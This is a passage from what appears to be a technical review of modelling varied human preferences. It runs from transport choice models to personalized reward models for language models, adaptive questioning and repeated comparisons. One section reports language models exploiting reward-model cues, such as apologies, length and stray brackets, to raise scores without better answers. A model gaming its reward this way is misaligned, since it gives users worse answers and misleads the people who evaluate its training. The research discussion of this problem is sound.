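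Peterson and colleagues' results suggest a similar problem with attitudes to risk. When they used one curve to describe how people weighted probabilities in all 9,831 pairs of gambles, people seemed to overweight small probabilities much less than earlier studies had found. When the model could switch between two curves, one of them showed the strong overweighting found in earlier studies. The single curve probably blends different ways of treating probability, so it may describe few actual decisions well. However, the one-curve model predicted the more popular gamble only two percentage points less often than the two-curve model.

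#### Does a preference matter if it changes no prediction?

One reply is that a preference with no effect on any prediction isn't worth modelling, because modelling it would add parameters and noise, and nobody would notice if it were left out.

This is a good argument when the analyst only needs to forecast a population's choices among familiar options. A bus company that wants to know how many passengers to expect next month, at about the current fares, doesn't need to know how tastes vary among them. The travel data support the argument, because the multinomial logit forecast trips by people outside the training data about as well as models with several times as many parameters.

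But a held-out test checks only some of a model's predictions. The nested logit and its mixed version predicted new people's vaccine choices almost equally well, but their predictions differed by 11 percentage points when waits and fees became extreme. The decision tree's predictions matched those of expected utility until the prizes changed. The usual test leaves out the predictions an analyst needs to design a new option, set a price outside the observed range or serve a particular person.

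The reply also depends on prediction being the goal. A city deciding whether a lift is worth its cost needs to know how much people gain from it, and the impossibility result on pooled choices showed that choices alone can't always reveal that.

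## Experiments with reward models for language models

The transport models could allow for differences between people because each traveller had made many similar choices. People who judge chatbot answers often make only a few comparisons, each on a different prompt, and a network may represent each answer with thousands of numbers. A reward model that does not assume everyone has the same utility function therefore needs some other simplification.

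### Shared directions and personal weights

The usual replacement is a low-rank model, which assumes that everyone's reward function is a blend of a few shared ones. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, built one as follows:

1. Pass the prompt $q$ and an answer $y$ through an existing reward model, but keep the network's internal representation $e(q, y)$, a list of 4,096 numbers, instead of the final score.
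2. Choose $K$ directions $a_1, \dots, a_K$ in that representation. Each direction gives the answer a score, $a_k \cdot e(q, y)$.
3. Give each person $n$ a list of $K$ weights and add up the weighted scores:

$$r_n(q, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\; a_k \cdot e(q, y)$$

4. Adjust the directions and everyone's weights together until each person's own comparisons are as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.
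5. For a new person, keep the directions fixed and fit only the $K$ weights from a few comparisons.

In LoRe, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose one direction measures precision and another measures warmth. Answer A scores 2 for precision and 0 for warmth, while answer B scores 1 and 3. Someone with weights of 0.9 for precision and 0.1 for warmth gives A a reward of 1.8 and B a reward of 1.2. Someone with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gives A 0.8 and B 2.2.

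$K$ is a regularization setting. At $K = 1$, each person's weight in LoRe must be 1, so everyone shares one function. At the other extreme, separate functions for 200 people would take 819,200 numbers. With $K = 8$, the model needs about 34,000, and each new person adds only eight. More data won't help if $K$ is too small to represent the variety of people's tastes.

### Accuracy on real and simulated people

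Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three data sets that later studies also used. PRISM contains the feedback of 1,500 people from 75 countries on conversations with chatbots. TL;DR contains comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. PersonalLLM uses simulated people, and each simulated person's true reward is a weighted mix of the scores of ten existing reward models.

The published results on PRISM covered 643 known and 643 new people who had given fewer than four comparisons each on average. LoRe picked the preferred answer 71% of the time for both groups, while a single reward model did so 64% of the time for known people and 61% for new ones.

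In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found an error in LoRe's released code, which stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list. The rejected answers therefore reached the network with stray brackets and quotation marks, which the model could use to identify the preferred answer. With the error corrected, LoRe's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. According to private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, the error had affected the published accuracies, so the reported gains are not reliable evidence.

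Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) ran a new comparison in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. Their own method, variational reward factorization, treats a person's tastes as uncertain. It turns each of the person's comparisons into a bell curve over a space of possible tastes and multiplies the curves together, so the combined curve narrows as the person makes more comparisons. Each of the $K$ shared reward functions also has a bell curve in this space, and the method gives more weight to the functions whose curves are closest to the person's.

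The method also discounts a prediction when the shared functions disagree about it. If $\mu$ is the weighted average of their score differences between two answers and $s^2$ is the weighted variance, the predicted probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the usual 3.14. With $\mu = 1$, the prediction is 73% when the functions agree, but 65% when their variance is 4.

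The table shows the share of held-out comparisons that each model got right, for known people and then for new ones. The variational method used $K = 12$ on PRISM and $K = 8$ elsewhere.

| Data | People (known, new) | Comparisons per person (known, new) | Single reward model | LoRe | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 623, 623 | 9, 10 | 60.0%, 60.2% | 60.4%, 59.7% | 62.1%, 61.6% |
| TL;DR | 20, 20 | 150, 50 | 61.5%, 60.4% | 62.3%, 61.0% | 63.3%, 62.4% |
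| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000, 1,000 | 45, 9 | 90.3%, 90.5% | 89.4%, 88.6% | 95.6%, 95.1% |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | 1,000, 1,000 | 45, 9 | 94.8%, 94.6% | 92.7%, 92.5% | 96.8%, 96.4% |

For real people, dropping the single reward function improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points at best. The gain was larger for the very diverse simulated people, each of whom nearly copies one of the ten reward models, but that population has exactly the structure a low-rank model assumes. Even for these simulated people, the single reward function was right 90% of the time. One likely reason is that each comparison paired a person's highest-scored answer out of eight with their lowest-scored one, and answers that far apart probably differ in ways most of the ten models agree on.

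It is also unclear how much of the gain on PRISM comes from learning each person's preferences. For new people, the variational method's lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when each person had supplied only one comparison. One comparison gives little information about a person's preferences, so much of the lead may come from better training of the shared functions.

Lee and colleagues' model was less accurate without its regularization. Accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the single reward model, when they removed either the discount for disagreement or the term that keeps the $K$ shared functions' bell curves apart. A further penalty shrinks each person toward the shared bell curves, much as Chen and colleagues shrank consumers toward the average of their group. Without this penalty, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 93.3% on the very diverse simulated people and from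 61.8% to 60.8% on PRISM. Shrinking everyone toward one central bell curve instead gave 91.7% and 60.2%, worse than not shrinking at all.

### How much of the reward people share

Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to separate what people share from what is personal. They split each person's weights into a common part and a deviation:

$$w_{nk} = \bar{w}_k + \delta_{nk}$$

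Separate squared penalties apply to the common reward and the deviations. Weights may be negative, so one person can reward what another penalizes even with $K = 1$. Setting every $\delta_{nk}$ to zero leaves a single reward model, and the drop in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes.

They fitted the model to 200 people from Community Alignment, a data set of comparisons from five countries. The median person in this group had made 225 comparisons, far more than anyone in PRISM. The results are averages over values of $K$ from 5 to 20.

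| Model | Correct on training data | Correct on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | – | 64% |
| LoRe, without a penalty | 99.5% | 61% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 72.5% | 67% |
| The same, common part only | – | 67% |

Removing the personal part changed held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Completely removing the penalty on the deviations produced no gain, so the penalty was not hiding personal tastes. Restricting the test to the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons also produced no gain.

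The personal part did not help with new people either. Eldagla and colleagues learned the common reward from 140 people and then adapted it to 60 others:

| Comparisons from the new person | Common reward | With personal adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

These losses are small, and in some rows no bigger than the variation between runs, but no amount of data produced a gain. In the transport data, however, a traveller's first few trips greatly improved forecasts of later ones. Travellers repeat much the same choice, often out of habit, whereas a person who compares answers about tax and then about poetry gives two rather different kinds of evidence about their preferences.

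Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the method could find personal tastes by testing it on 60 simulated people who disagreed strongly. A single reward function got 52% of their comparisons right, and personal ones got 91%. The researchers also planted a taste in the PRISM data by making half the people favour one direction and half its opposite. The model then reached 83% accuracy, compared with 54% without the planted taste. So the method would have found strong, consistent personal tastes if they had appeared in the network's representation of the answers.

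It could have missed weaker ones, or tastes that change with the topic. The representation also came from a reward model trained on pooled comparisons, which may have discarded features that matter to only a few people. And 67% accuracy leaves a third of the comparisons unexplained. Nearly everything the model could predict in this setup was common to the group, but people may differ more in what they value than these predictions show.

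The preferences that one group of judges shares may not carry over to another group. A reward learned from PRISM got 60% of the Community Alignment comparisons right. In the same test, the existing reward model got 64% right, and a reward fitted to Community Alignment itself got 70%.

### Does accuracy rise with K?

On Community Alignment, Reward Basis Decomposition did equally well at every $K$ from 1 to 20. LoRe nearly matched the existing reward model at $K = 1$ but fell about 3 points below it at higher $K$. With roughly 27,000 training comparisons and 34,000 parameters at $K = 8$, a model without a penalty can memorize most of the answers. Reward Basis Decomposition has the same number of directions, but its penalties and early stopping when validation results level off prevent this.

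Lee and colleagues tried values of $K$ from 4 to 20. Accuracy peaked at $K = 8$ on PersonalLLM and TL;DR and at $K = 12$ on PRISM, then declined slightly. On the simulated people who disagreed strongly, the accuracy of Reward Basis Decomposition levelled off by $K = 4$.

A large $K$ therefore does little harm when something else constrains the model. There is also little harm in using a small $K$ if people differ in only a few ways that can be detected from the comparisons. Raising $K$ did not produce a large gain in any of these tests on real people.

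### Mixtures of reward models

A mixture assumes that each comparison comes from one of several hidden groups with different reward functions. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the groups' shares depend on the prompt:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(q)\; \sigma\big(r_k(q, y^+) - r_k(q, y^-)\big)$$

This is a latent class model in which $\pi_k(q)$, the share of group $k$, can be high for a question about physics and low for a request for a joke. A small network called a router sets the shares, and a penalty stops it from giving one group all the share for every prompt.

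Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data or network size can remove when the groups disagree. Their bound averages over pairs of answers before it compares the groups. That step makes the bound zero if the same language model independently generates both answers, because every group then prefers the first answer half the time on average. But the proof also works one pair at a time, and then the extra log loss is at least

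$$2\rho K \times \text{(average variance of the groups' choice probabilities)}$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest group's share. With two equal groups that choose an answer 90% and 10% of the time, as in Hess and van Cranenburgh's example, the variance is 0.16 and the bound is 0.32. The best single model actually loses 0.37. However, this loss is relative to a model that knows which group the judge belongs to, and a mixture without that knowledge does no better than the single model.

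Shen and colleagues used two data sets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, in which raters had scored answers on separate qualities such as clarity and humour. They turned each quality's scores into comparisons, pooled the comparisons without quality labels, and trained up to ten reward functions on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. They then gave the router 50 examples per quality, each with a description of what the judge wanted.

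| Quality in RPR | Single reward model | Mixture with router |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific rigour | 33% | 81% |
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 86% |
| Clarity | 47% | 92% |
| Storytelling | 84% | 75% |
| Linguistic creativity | 87% | 86% |
| Humour | 88% | 91% |
| Average of all nine | 66% | 82% |

The single model did worse than chance on rigour, accuracy and clarity. Those three qualities accounted for about 2,000 comparisons in the data set, while creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity and humour accounted for about 3,300. The single model seems to have learned the preferences of the larger cluster and applied them to everyone.

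The result shows how poorly one function can fit a minority standard, but the researchers had sharpened the conflict by dropping training pairs on which all the qualities agreed. When they trained instead on a large general collection of comparisons, the single model averaged 80% on the same RPR test and the mixture averaged 81%. On HelpSteer2, the mixture led by 2 points. The mixture also had an advantage because it was given information about what the judge wanted, and the single model was not.

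On RPR, models with one or five reward functions were less accurate because they underfitted the nine qualities. With more than five, the accuracy of the best function for each quality stayed about level, but the router needed more labelled examples to choose among them.

### Training on several rated qualities

Another way to make a reward model less simple is to have it predict several ratings as well as an overall score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, did both with one network by minimizing

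$$-\log \sigma\big(r(q, y^+) - r(q, y^-)\big) + \sum_j \big(s_j(q, y) - t_j\big)^2$$

averaged over the data. Here $r$ is the overall score, $s_j$ is the predicted rating on quality $j$, and $t_j$ is the actual rating. The comparisons and the rated answers can come from different data sets. Both kinds of output are weighted sums of the same internal representation, so training on the ratings forces the network to keep track of qualities such as correctness and verbosity even when only the overall score is used later.

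Zhang and colleagues compared this with other ways of regularizing a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Training method | 400,000 comparisons | 40,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Single score, penalizing overconfidence | 70.6% | 61.1% |
| Three reward models combined | 71.0% | 65.2% |
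| Single score, also trained to write answers (best version) | 71.5% | 69.5% |
| Joint training on ratings | 72.8% | 71.0% |

Label smoothing, which penalizes overconfidence, helped with the larger data set and hurt with the smaller one, although penalties usually help most when data are scarce. Joint training did best with both data sets. It also improved the predicted ratings. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on 20,000 rated answers scored 66.0%. With 40,000 ordinary comparisons added, the average of its ratings scored 79.9%.

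The extra outputs partly restrict the network by limiting which internal representations it can use. This helps explain why a model with more to predict can generalize better, and it makes "simple" and "complex" poor labels for the two designs.

### When training exploits the reward model

The case for a simple reward model is stronger when a language model is trained on its scores. A flexible reward model can be accurate because it has learned cues that accompany good answers in its data. The language model can then learn to produce those cues in answers that aren't good.

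*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score apologies highly, which the language model then exploited. Length is a more familiar cue. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning pushed answers close to the maximum length the system allowed, while a penalty for moving away from the starting model kept them shorter. LoRe had the same problem with stray brackets. All of its shared directions converged on them, so a model meant to capture variety learned a single cue unrelated to preference.

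Selecting the highest-scoring answers makes random errors harmful too. Suppose 405 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution. The answer with the highest score will then appear about three standard deviations better than average, entirely because of error. Noisier estimates contain more error for training to exploit, which is a good reason to accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

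Zhang and colleagues ran simulations that treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. When they trained a language model on the scores of a plain 2-billion-parameter reward model, true quality rose slowly and then declined, while the learned score kept rising. With joint training on ratings, true quality rose throughout. A plain reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter network showed no clear sign of exploitation when the prompts differed from its training data, so the more flexible network was not more exploitable in that test.

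Favoring simple models doesn't reliably remove surface cues, because many of those cues are simple. In the bus example, a penalty shrank the weight on the rare attribute far more than the weight on the common one. Answers differ in length in nearly every comparison, while a subtle factual error may matter in only a few. A general penalty could therefore erase the weight on accuracy and leave the weight on length almost intact. Length isn't always a useful cue, though, and in Community Alignment, picking the answer with more words matched people's choices only 51% of the time.

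Regularization aimed at a particular cue has worked better. *reWordBench* (2025) penalizes a reward model for giving paraphrases different scores. Stronger regularization made the model's rankings more robust, even to changes that were not paraphrases. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits reward models to remove biases they have already learned. One version raised average accuracy across five models by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points on three tests of such biases. Both methods require someone to know which differences between answers shouldn't matter.

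In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeated rounds of collecting data and retraining also reduced exploitation of the reward model, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and some exploitation remained. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that updating an incomplete utility function can prevent the harm that a fixed one causes.

### Varying the strength of regularization

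If flexibility were the main danger, stronger regularization should noticeably improve accuracy, at least up to a point. Several experiments have directly varied the strength of regularization.

*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested a penalty that keeps scores near zero, with weights from 0 to 0.1. It also tried dividing scores by the logarithm of the answer's length. The final model uses neither. Lee and colleagues varied the penalty that pulls estimates for individual people toward the shared bell curves. A weight of 0.001 worked best on all three data sets, and accuracy was lower at 0 and at 0.1. Eldagla and colleagues tried strengths from 0.001 to 10 for both their penalties. Validation accuracy differed by about 0.1 percentage points between settings, while changing the random starting point moved it by about 3 points.

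A penalty can greatly change the size of the scores while barely changing the ranking. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded judgments such as "slightly better". Their scores grew without limit when there was no penalty and stayed stable with a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1. The unpenalized weight for a person who chose the step-free entrance five times out of five also grew without limit.

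Reward models are usually trained for only one pass through the data, a form of early stopping. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly even after five passes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites several studies with strong results after two or more passes and describes 120 reward models trained for between one and three.

Lee and colleagues increased the network from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The larger network did not overfit, but accuracy on PRISM rose only from 60.9% to 61.6%, and training took 5.5 times as long. These networks are all much smaller than the largest reward models in use.

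Most of these results are only about accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that two reward models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how fast a language model improves under them. Improvement is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to most of the answers the language model currently produces. A penalty that compresses scores without reordering them could therefore slow training even though accuracy stays the same.

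A reward model can also predict choices better than chance and still give bad probabilities. On TL;DR, Lee and colleagues' single reward model picked the right summary about 60% of the time, but its log loss was 0.76 with 100 comparisons per known person and 0.73 with 150. The model was so overconfident that it did worse than always predicting 50%, which would have given a loss of 0.69. The variational method reduced the loss to 0.69 with 100 comparisons and 0.72 with 150, so it was at most slightly better than always predicting 50% in the first case and worse in the second.

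### What happens to rare preferences

None of these experiments varied a reward model's regularization and measured the loss of minority or rare preferences alongside average accuracy. That would be the most direct test of how much regularization distorts learned preferences, and it appears to be missing from research on language models.

Average accuracy can't show whether a model has learned a minority's preferences, just as it couldn't reveal the travellers who needed a lift. If 5% of people disagree with the rest on a fifth of all comparisons, a model that gets every one of those disagreements wrong loses only 1 percentage point of average accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' results on PRISM, the standard deviation between repeated runs of a single method was as high as 1 percentage point.

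The closest evidence comes from MiCRo, where using several reward functions instead of one greatly improved accuracy on neglected qualities. But that experiment relaxed a limit on the number of reward functions rather than varying the strength of a penalty, and the minorities it studied were rating standards rather than people. Zhang and colleagues' simulations cannot fill this gap either, because their "true" quality comes from a reward model that uses one score for everyone.

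Other researchers assume that reward models represent minorities' preferences poorly, and try to correct this. *PAFO* (2026) argues that even a personalized reward model tends to learn the majority's preferences when it trains on everyone's data. It therefore continues training a separate copy of the model for each minority group, on that group's data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds reward models for individual countries from PRISM, using only the comparisons on which a country's participants disagree with a global reward model. Both methods require knowing which group each person belongs to.

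*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which studies image generators, instead treats minority judgments as harmful and reduces their influence on training. It identifies them by how confident and consistent the labels are. This is sensible if the unusual labels are mistakes, but if they reflect unusual tastes, it erases the preferences that a more flexible model would be meant to recover, and average accuracy may well improve in the process.

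Regularizing the language model instead of the reward model can have the opposite effect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a fully trained language model gives only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, however many people prefer another. The penalty preserves some of the starting model's variety, but that variety may not reflect how many people hold each preference. As Gölz and colleagues showed, staying close to the starting model can also greatly increase the worst-case loss in average utility.

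## Questions and data that can reveal complex preferences

Even a flexible model can learn a complex preference only from choices that the preference affected. An analyst who expects simple preferences may never ask the questions that produce such choices, so this expectation can distort the results before anyone fits a model.

### Letting the model choose the questions

Adaptive questioning, also called active learning, aims to learn a person's preferences from as few answers as possible. After each answer, the software updates the probability of each possible set of taste weights and picks the question that should narrow them down most. For a choice between two options, a common measure of how informative question $x$ would be is

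$$\text{gain}(x) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\beta[p_\beta(x)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[H(p_\beta(x))\big], \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Here $p_\beta(x)$ is the probability that someone with weights $\beta$ picks the first option, and $H$ measures how uncertain the answer is. If two equally likely sets of weights predict 90% and 10%, the gain is 0.37. If both predict 50%, the gain is zero, because each answer is equally likely under both sets.

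The software calculates this gain from the assumed model, so a wrong model can lead it to choose poor questions. Suppose a passenger rates the annoyance of a delay from 0 to 100, and annoyance rises with the square of the delay, reaching 100 at 60 minutes. An analyst who assumes a straight line can learn its slope fastest by asking only about delays of 0 and 60 minutes. The fitted line then predicts a rating of 50 for a 30-minute delay, but the passenger would rate it 25. If the questions were spread evenly over the hour, the best-fitting line would predict about 33, and its mean squared error over all delays would be one sixth as large. The analyst also can't detect the mistake from the answers at 0 and 60 minutes, because a straight line fits them perfectly.

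The scores of a misspecified Bradley-Terry model depend on which pairs people compare, and with adaptive questioning, the model also determines those pairs.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested this on simulated people who accepted or rejected gambles. Each gamble paid $G$ with probability $p$ and otherwise lost $L$. The fitted model was a simple form of expected utility:

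$$V = p\,G^{\alpha} - (1-p)\,L^{\alpha}$$

The fitted model's single parameter, $\alpha$, describes how quickly extra money loses its value. The simulated people followed prospect theory, so they also misjudged probabilities and gave losses up to twice the weight of equal gains. For example, a person with $\alpha = 0.8$ who weights losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains and judges probabilities correctly accepts an even chance of winning 12 or losing 10 only 25% of the time. The fitted model can't predict less than 50% for that gamble with any value of $\alpha$. It gets closest with $\alpha$ near zero, but that would make the person almost indifferent between taking and refusing any even-chance gamble, even one that wins 100 or loses 10.

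Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 100 questions each, drawn from 200 random gambles, and scored the predictions on all 200. When the simulated people followed expected utility, both adaptive and random questions led to nearly the best possible predictions, and adaptive questions reached that level sooner. When they followed prospect theory, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. This effect, called active learning bias, was generally larger when the true preferences were further from anything the model could represent.

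The researchers expected the bias to shrink if the model assumed noisier choices, because its predictions would be less confident and so less badly wrong. They thought the software might also choose a better range of questions. In the gamble test, the bias disappeared when they set the assumed choice sharpness to a tenth of its true value. In another simulation with yes-or-no answers, it shrank but remained.

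To separate the two explanations, Sloman and colleagues reran a simpler regression test with the noisier model but kept the questions chosen under the original one. The bias fell by nearly as much, so better questions explained almost none of the improvement. This limits the remedy's usefulness. In the delay example, assuming more noise would not move the line through the answers at 0 and 60 minutes. It would only reduce the penalty for the line's errors. Sloman and colleagues also suggest asking some exploratory questions, which could reveal the curve.

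#### Moral judgments

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, looked for similar problems with judgments such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They simulated people who sometimes followed a shallow decision tree or cared about combinations of features, then fitted a model that allowed for neither. When the mismatch was large, adaptive questions lost their advantage and did about as well as random ones, whereas in the gamble test they did worse. Such a mismatch is plausible, since half the participants in the kidney interviews described earlier used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

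Adaptive questions sometimes did worse than random ones when people changed their preferences drastically partway through and the cases had many features. The software was then choosing questions based on answers that no longer reflected the person's views. Wavering over close choices caused less trouble, and one of the two adaptive methods still beat random questions.

#### Surveys designed for people with equal tastes

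Most choice surveys use a fixed list of questions. Their designers usually assume that everyone has the same tastes, even if analysts later fit a latent class model to look for differences. Martínez-Cruz also simulated this mismatch. The estimates of willingness to pay were unbiased regardless of how many questions each person answered, and more questions made them more accurate. But some estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, even with extra questions. Designing questions for a simpler model than the one fitted later therefore reduced precision here. The gamble test produced bias because the fitted model itself was too simple.

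### What an even split can mean

Even well-chosen questions may fail to reveal how people differ if each person answers only one. Suppose half of a restaurant's customers like spicy food and the other half dislike it equally strongly. If two dishes differ only in spiciness, each wins 50% of comparisons, just as it would if nobody cared about spice.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this happens with any number of attributes. If half the population has taste weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$, then for every difference $x$ between two options,

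$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\beta\cdot x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No choice of pairs can therefore separate the two populations, even with an unlimited number of people.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds the possibility that people have no preference but have to pick something. The table shows three populations that look the same when each person makes one forced choice between A and B.

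| Population | Choose A | Same answer when asked again | Decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn and decides by chance | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two halves with firm, opposite preferences | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might treat these populations differently, averaging out the noise in the first, training separate models for the second, and asking the third a better question. The developer can identify the second by asking people again, and the third by offering a "no preference" button.

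### Asking the same person again

Count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, $\tau$, as the variance between people's average answers. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are two answers by the same person to the same question, then

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2$$

In the earlier population, half the people pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. Two different people disagree in 50% of cases, but a person contradicts their own earlier answer in only 18%. The gap between these two rates is always half of $\tau$, so here a gap of 0.32 gives $\tau = 0.64$. With only one answer per person, $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 1. If 70% of people chose A instead of 50%, that range would narrow only to 0 to 0.84.

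The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know the person's tastes. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, a population that chooses at random will look as if it has firm, opposing preferences. Waiting a few weeks between the questions would help if tastes stay the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that answers can also depend on the wording of the instructions and the order of the options, so it makes sense to vary both when repeating a question.

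Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee of classifying one question correctly with 95% probability requires about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 960 answers with a "no preference" button. This assumes that $\tau$ and the share of non-answers are each at least 0.1 from the cut-offs. These figures are very conservative. In a simulation with somewhat clearer differences, 512 single answers and at most 64 of each other kind per question were enough for good results. Even that many would be hard to collect in a project where nearly every comparison concerns a different prompt.

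#### From detecting disagreement to measuring average utility

Ranking options by average utility takes more repetition than detecting disagreement does. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from the fact that if person $n$ picks A with probability $p_n$, the difference in that person's utility between A and B is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p_n^k - (1-p_n)^k}{k}$$

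The term $p_n^k$ is the probability that the person picks A $k$ times in a row. An analyst who asks everyone $d$ times can therefore estimate the first $d$ terms and average them over people. The second term is always half the first, so a second answer never changes the ranking this method gives.

In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer A by 2 units and 30% prefer B by 6, so B is better on average. With a choice sharpness of 1, the sum favours A until each person has compared the same two options 71 times. With a sharpness of 0.5, eight comparisons per person are enough for the sum to favour B. People who almost always give the same answer reveal little about how strongly they feel until the analyst has asked them many times.

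Every method needs some repetition. With $d$ answers per person, the data reveal only the population averages of $p_n, p_n^2, \dots, p_n^d$, and two populations can have the same values for all of these even when different options have the higher average utility. Aiyer and Shao prove that a reliable ranking requires a number of repetitions proportional to $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between options. Three of their methods achieve this. A more obvious method, which estimates each person's utility difference, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results, needs a number that grows with $1/\Delta^2$. With a gap one-tenth as large, this method would need about 100 times as many repetitions, while the better ones would need only a fixed number more.

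One of the better methods varies the number of repetitions at random, so that most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person per task. All these methods assume that everyone has the same known choice sharpness and that repeated answers are independent. Independence is implausible when someone compares the same two texts 70 times. Existing data also lacks the repetitions these methods need. An early data set from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

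### Choosing among three options

Adding a third option can reveal disagreement even if each person answers only once. Suppose the restaurant's customers choose among a mild, a medium and a hot dish, and each step in spiciness adds 2 units of utility for half of them and subtracts 2 for the rest. Only 12% pick the medium dish, compared with 33% if nobody cared about spice.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari published in 2012. With unlimited people, one choice from three options per person is enough to determine the whole distribution of taste weights, under these conditions:

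- Utility is a weighted sum of known attributes, and each person chooses by the logit formula.
- The attributes vary freely over some range that includes zero.
- The options a person sees don't depend on that person's tastes.
- Extreme tastes are not too common. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this condition.

The theorem doesn't establish how many people a finite study needs. It also relies heavily on the logit formula. If customers avoided the medium dish because its name was unappealing, a researcher using the method could wrongly conclude that they were divided over spice.

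Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied pairwise choices by each person can replace rankings of three or more answers, so the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* overstates the result when it describes such rankings as necessary. However, each person must compare at least as many different pairs as there are attributes, which would mean at least 4,096 pairs for the network representation used in LoRe.

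The test of this idea used three simulated personality types, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each simulated person made one choice between phrases describing behaviour. The table shows how often the best model for each type predicted that type's choices.

| Training method | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Inferred groups, two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
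| Inferred groups, three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Known groups, more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The third option improved accuracy for the opposed types but slightly lowered it for the other. Even for the opposed types, accuracy stayed about 18 points below what was possible with known groups and more data, so tastes that can be identified in principle may still be learned poorly.

A developer who collects three-way choices should also avoid fitting a single score to them, because near-duplicate answers can reverse the ranking, as they did with the concise and informative answers.

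### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this tendency to measure strength of preference from one anonymous choice per person.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence about two options accumulates with random ups and downs. It drifts toward the better option at an average speed $v$, equal to the difference in utility, and the person chooses when the total reaches $b$ or $-b$. In this model,

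$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with choice sharpness $2b$. The second shows what choices alone leave out, as in these figures for a sharpness of 1:

| Difference in utility | Picks the preferred option | Average time, relative to an indifferent person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
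| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 60 | almost 100% | 0.03 |

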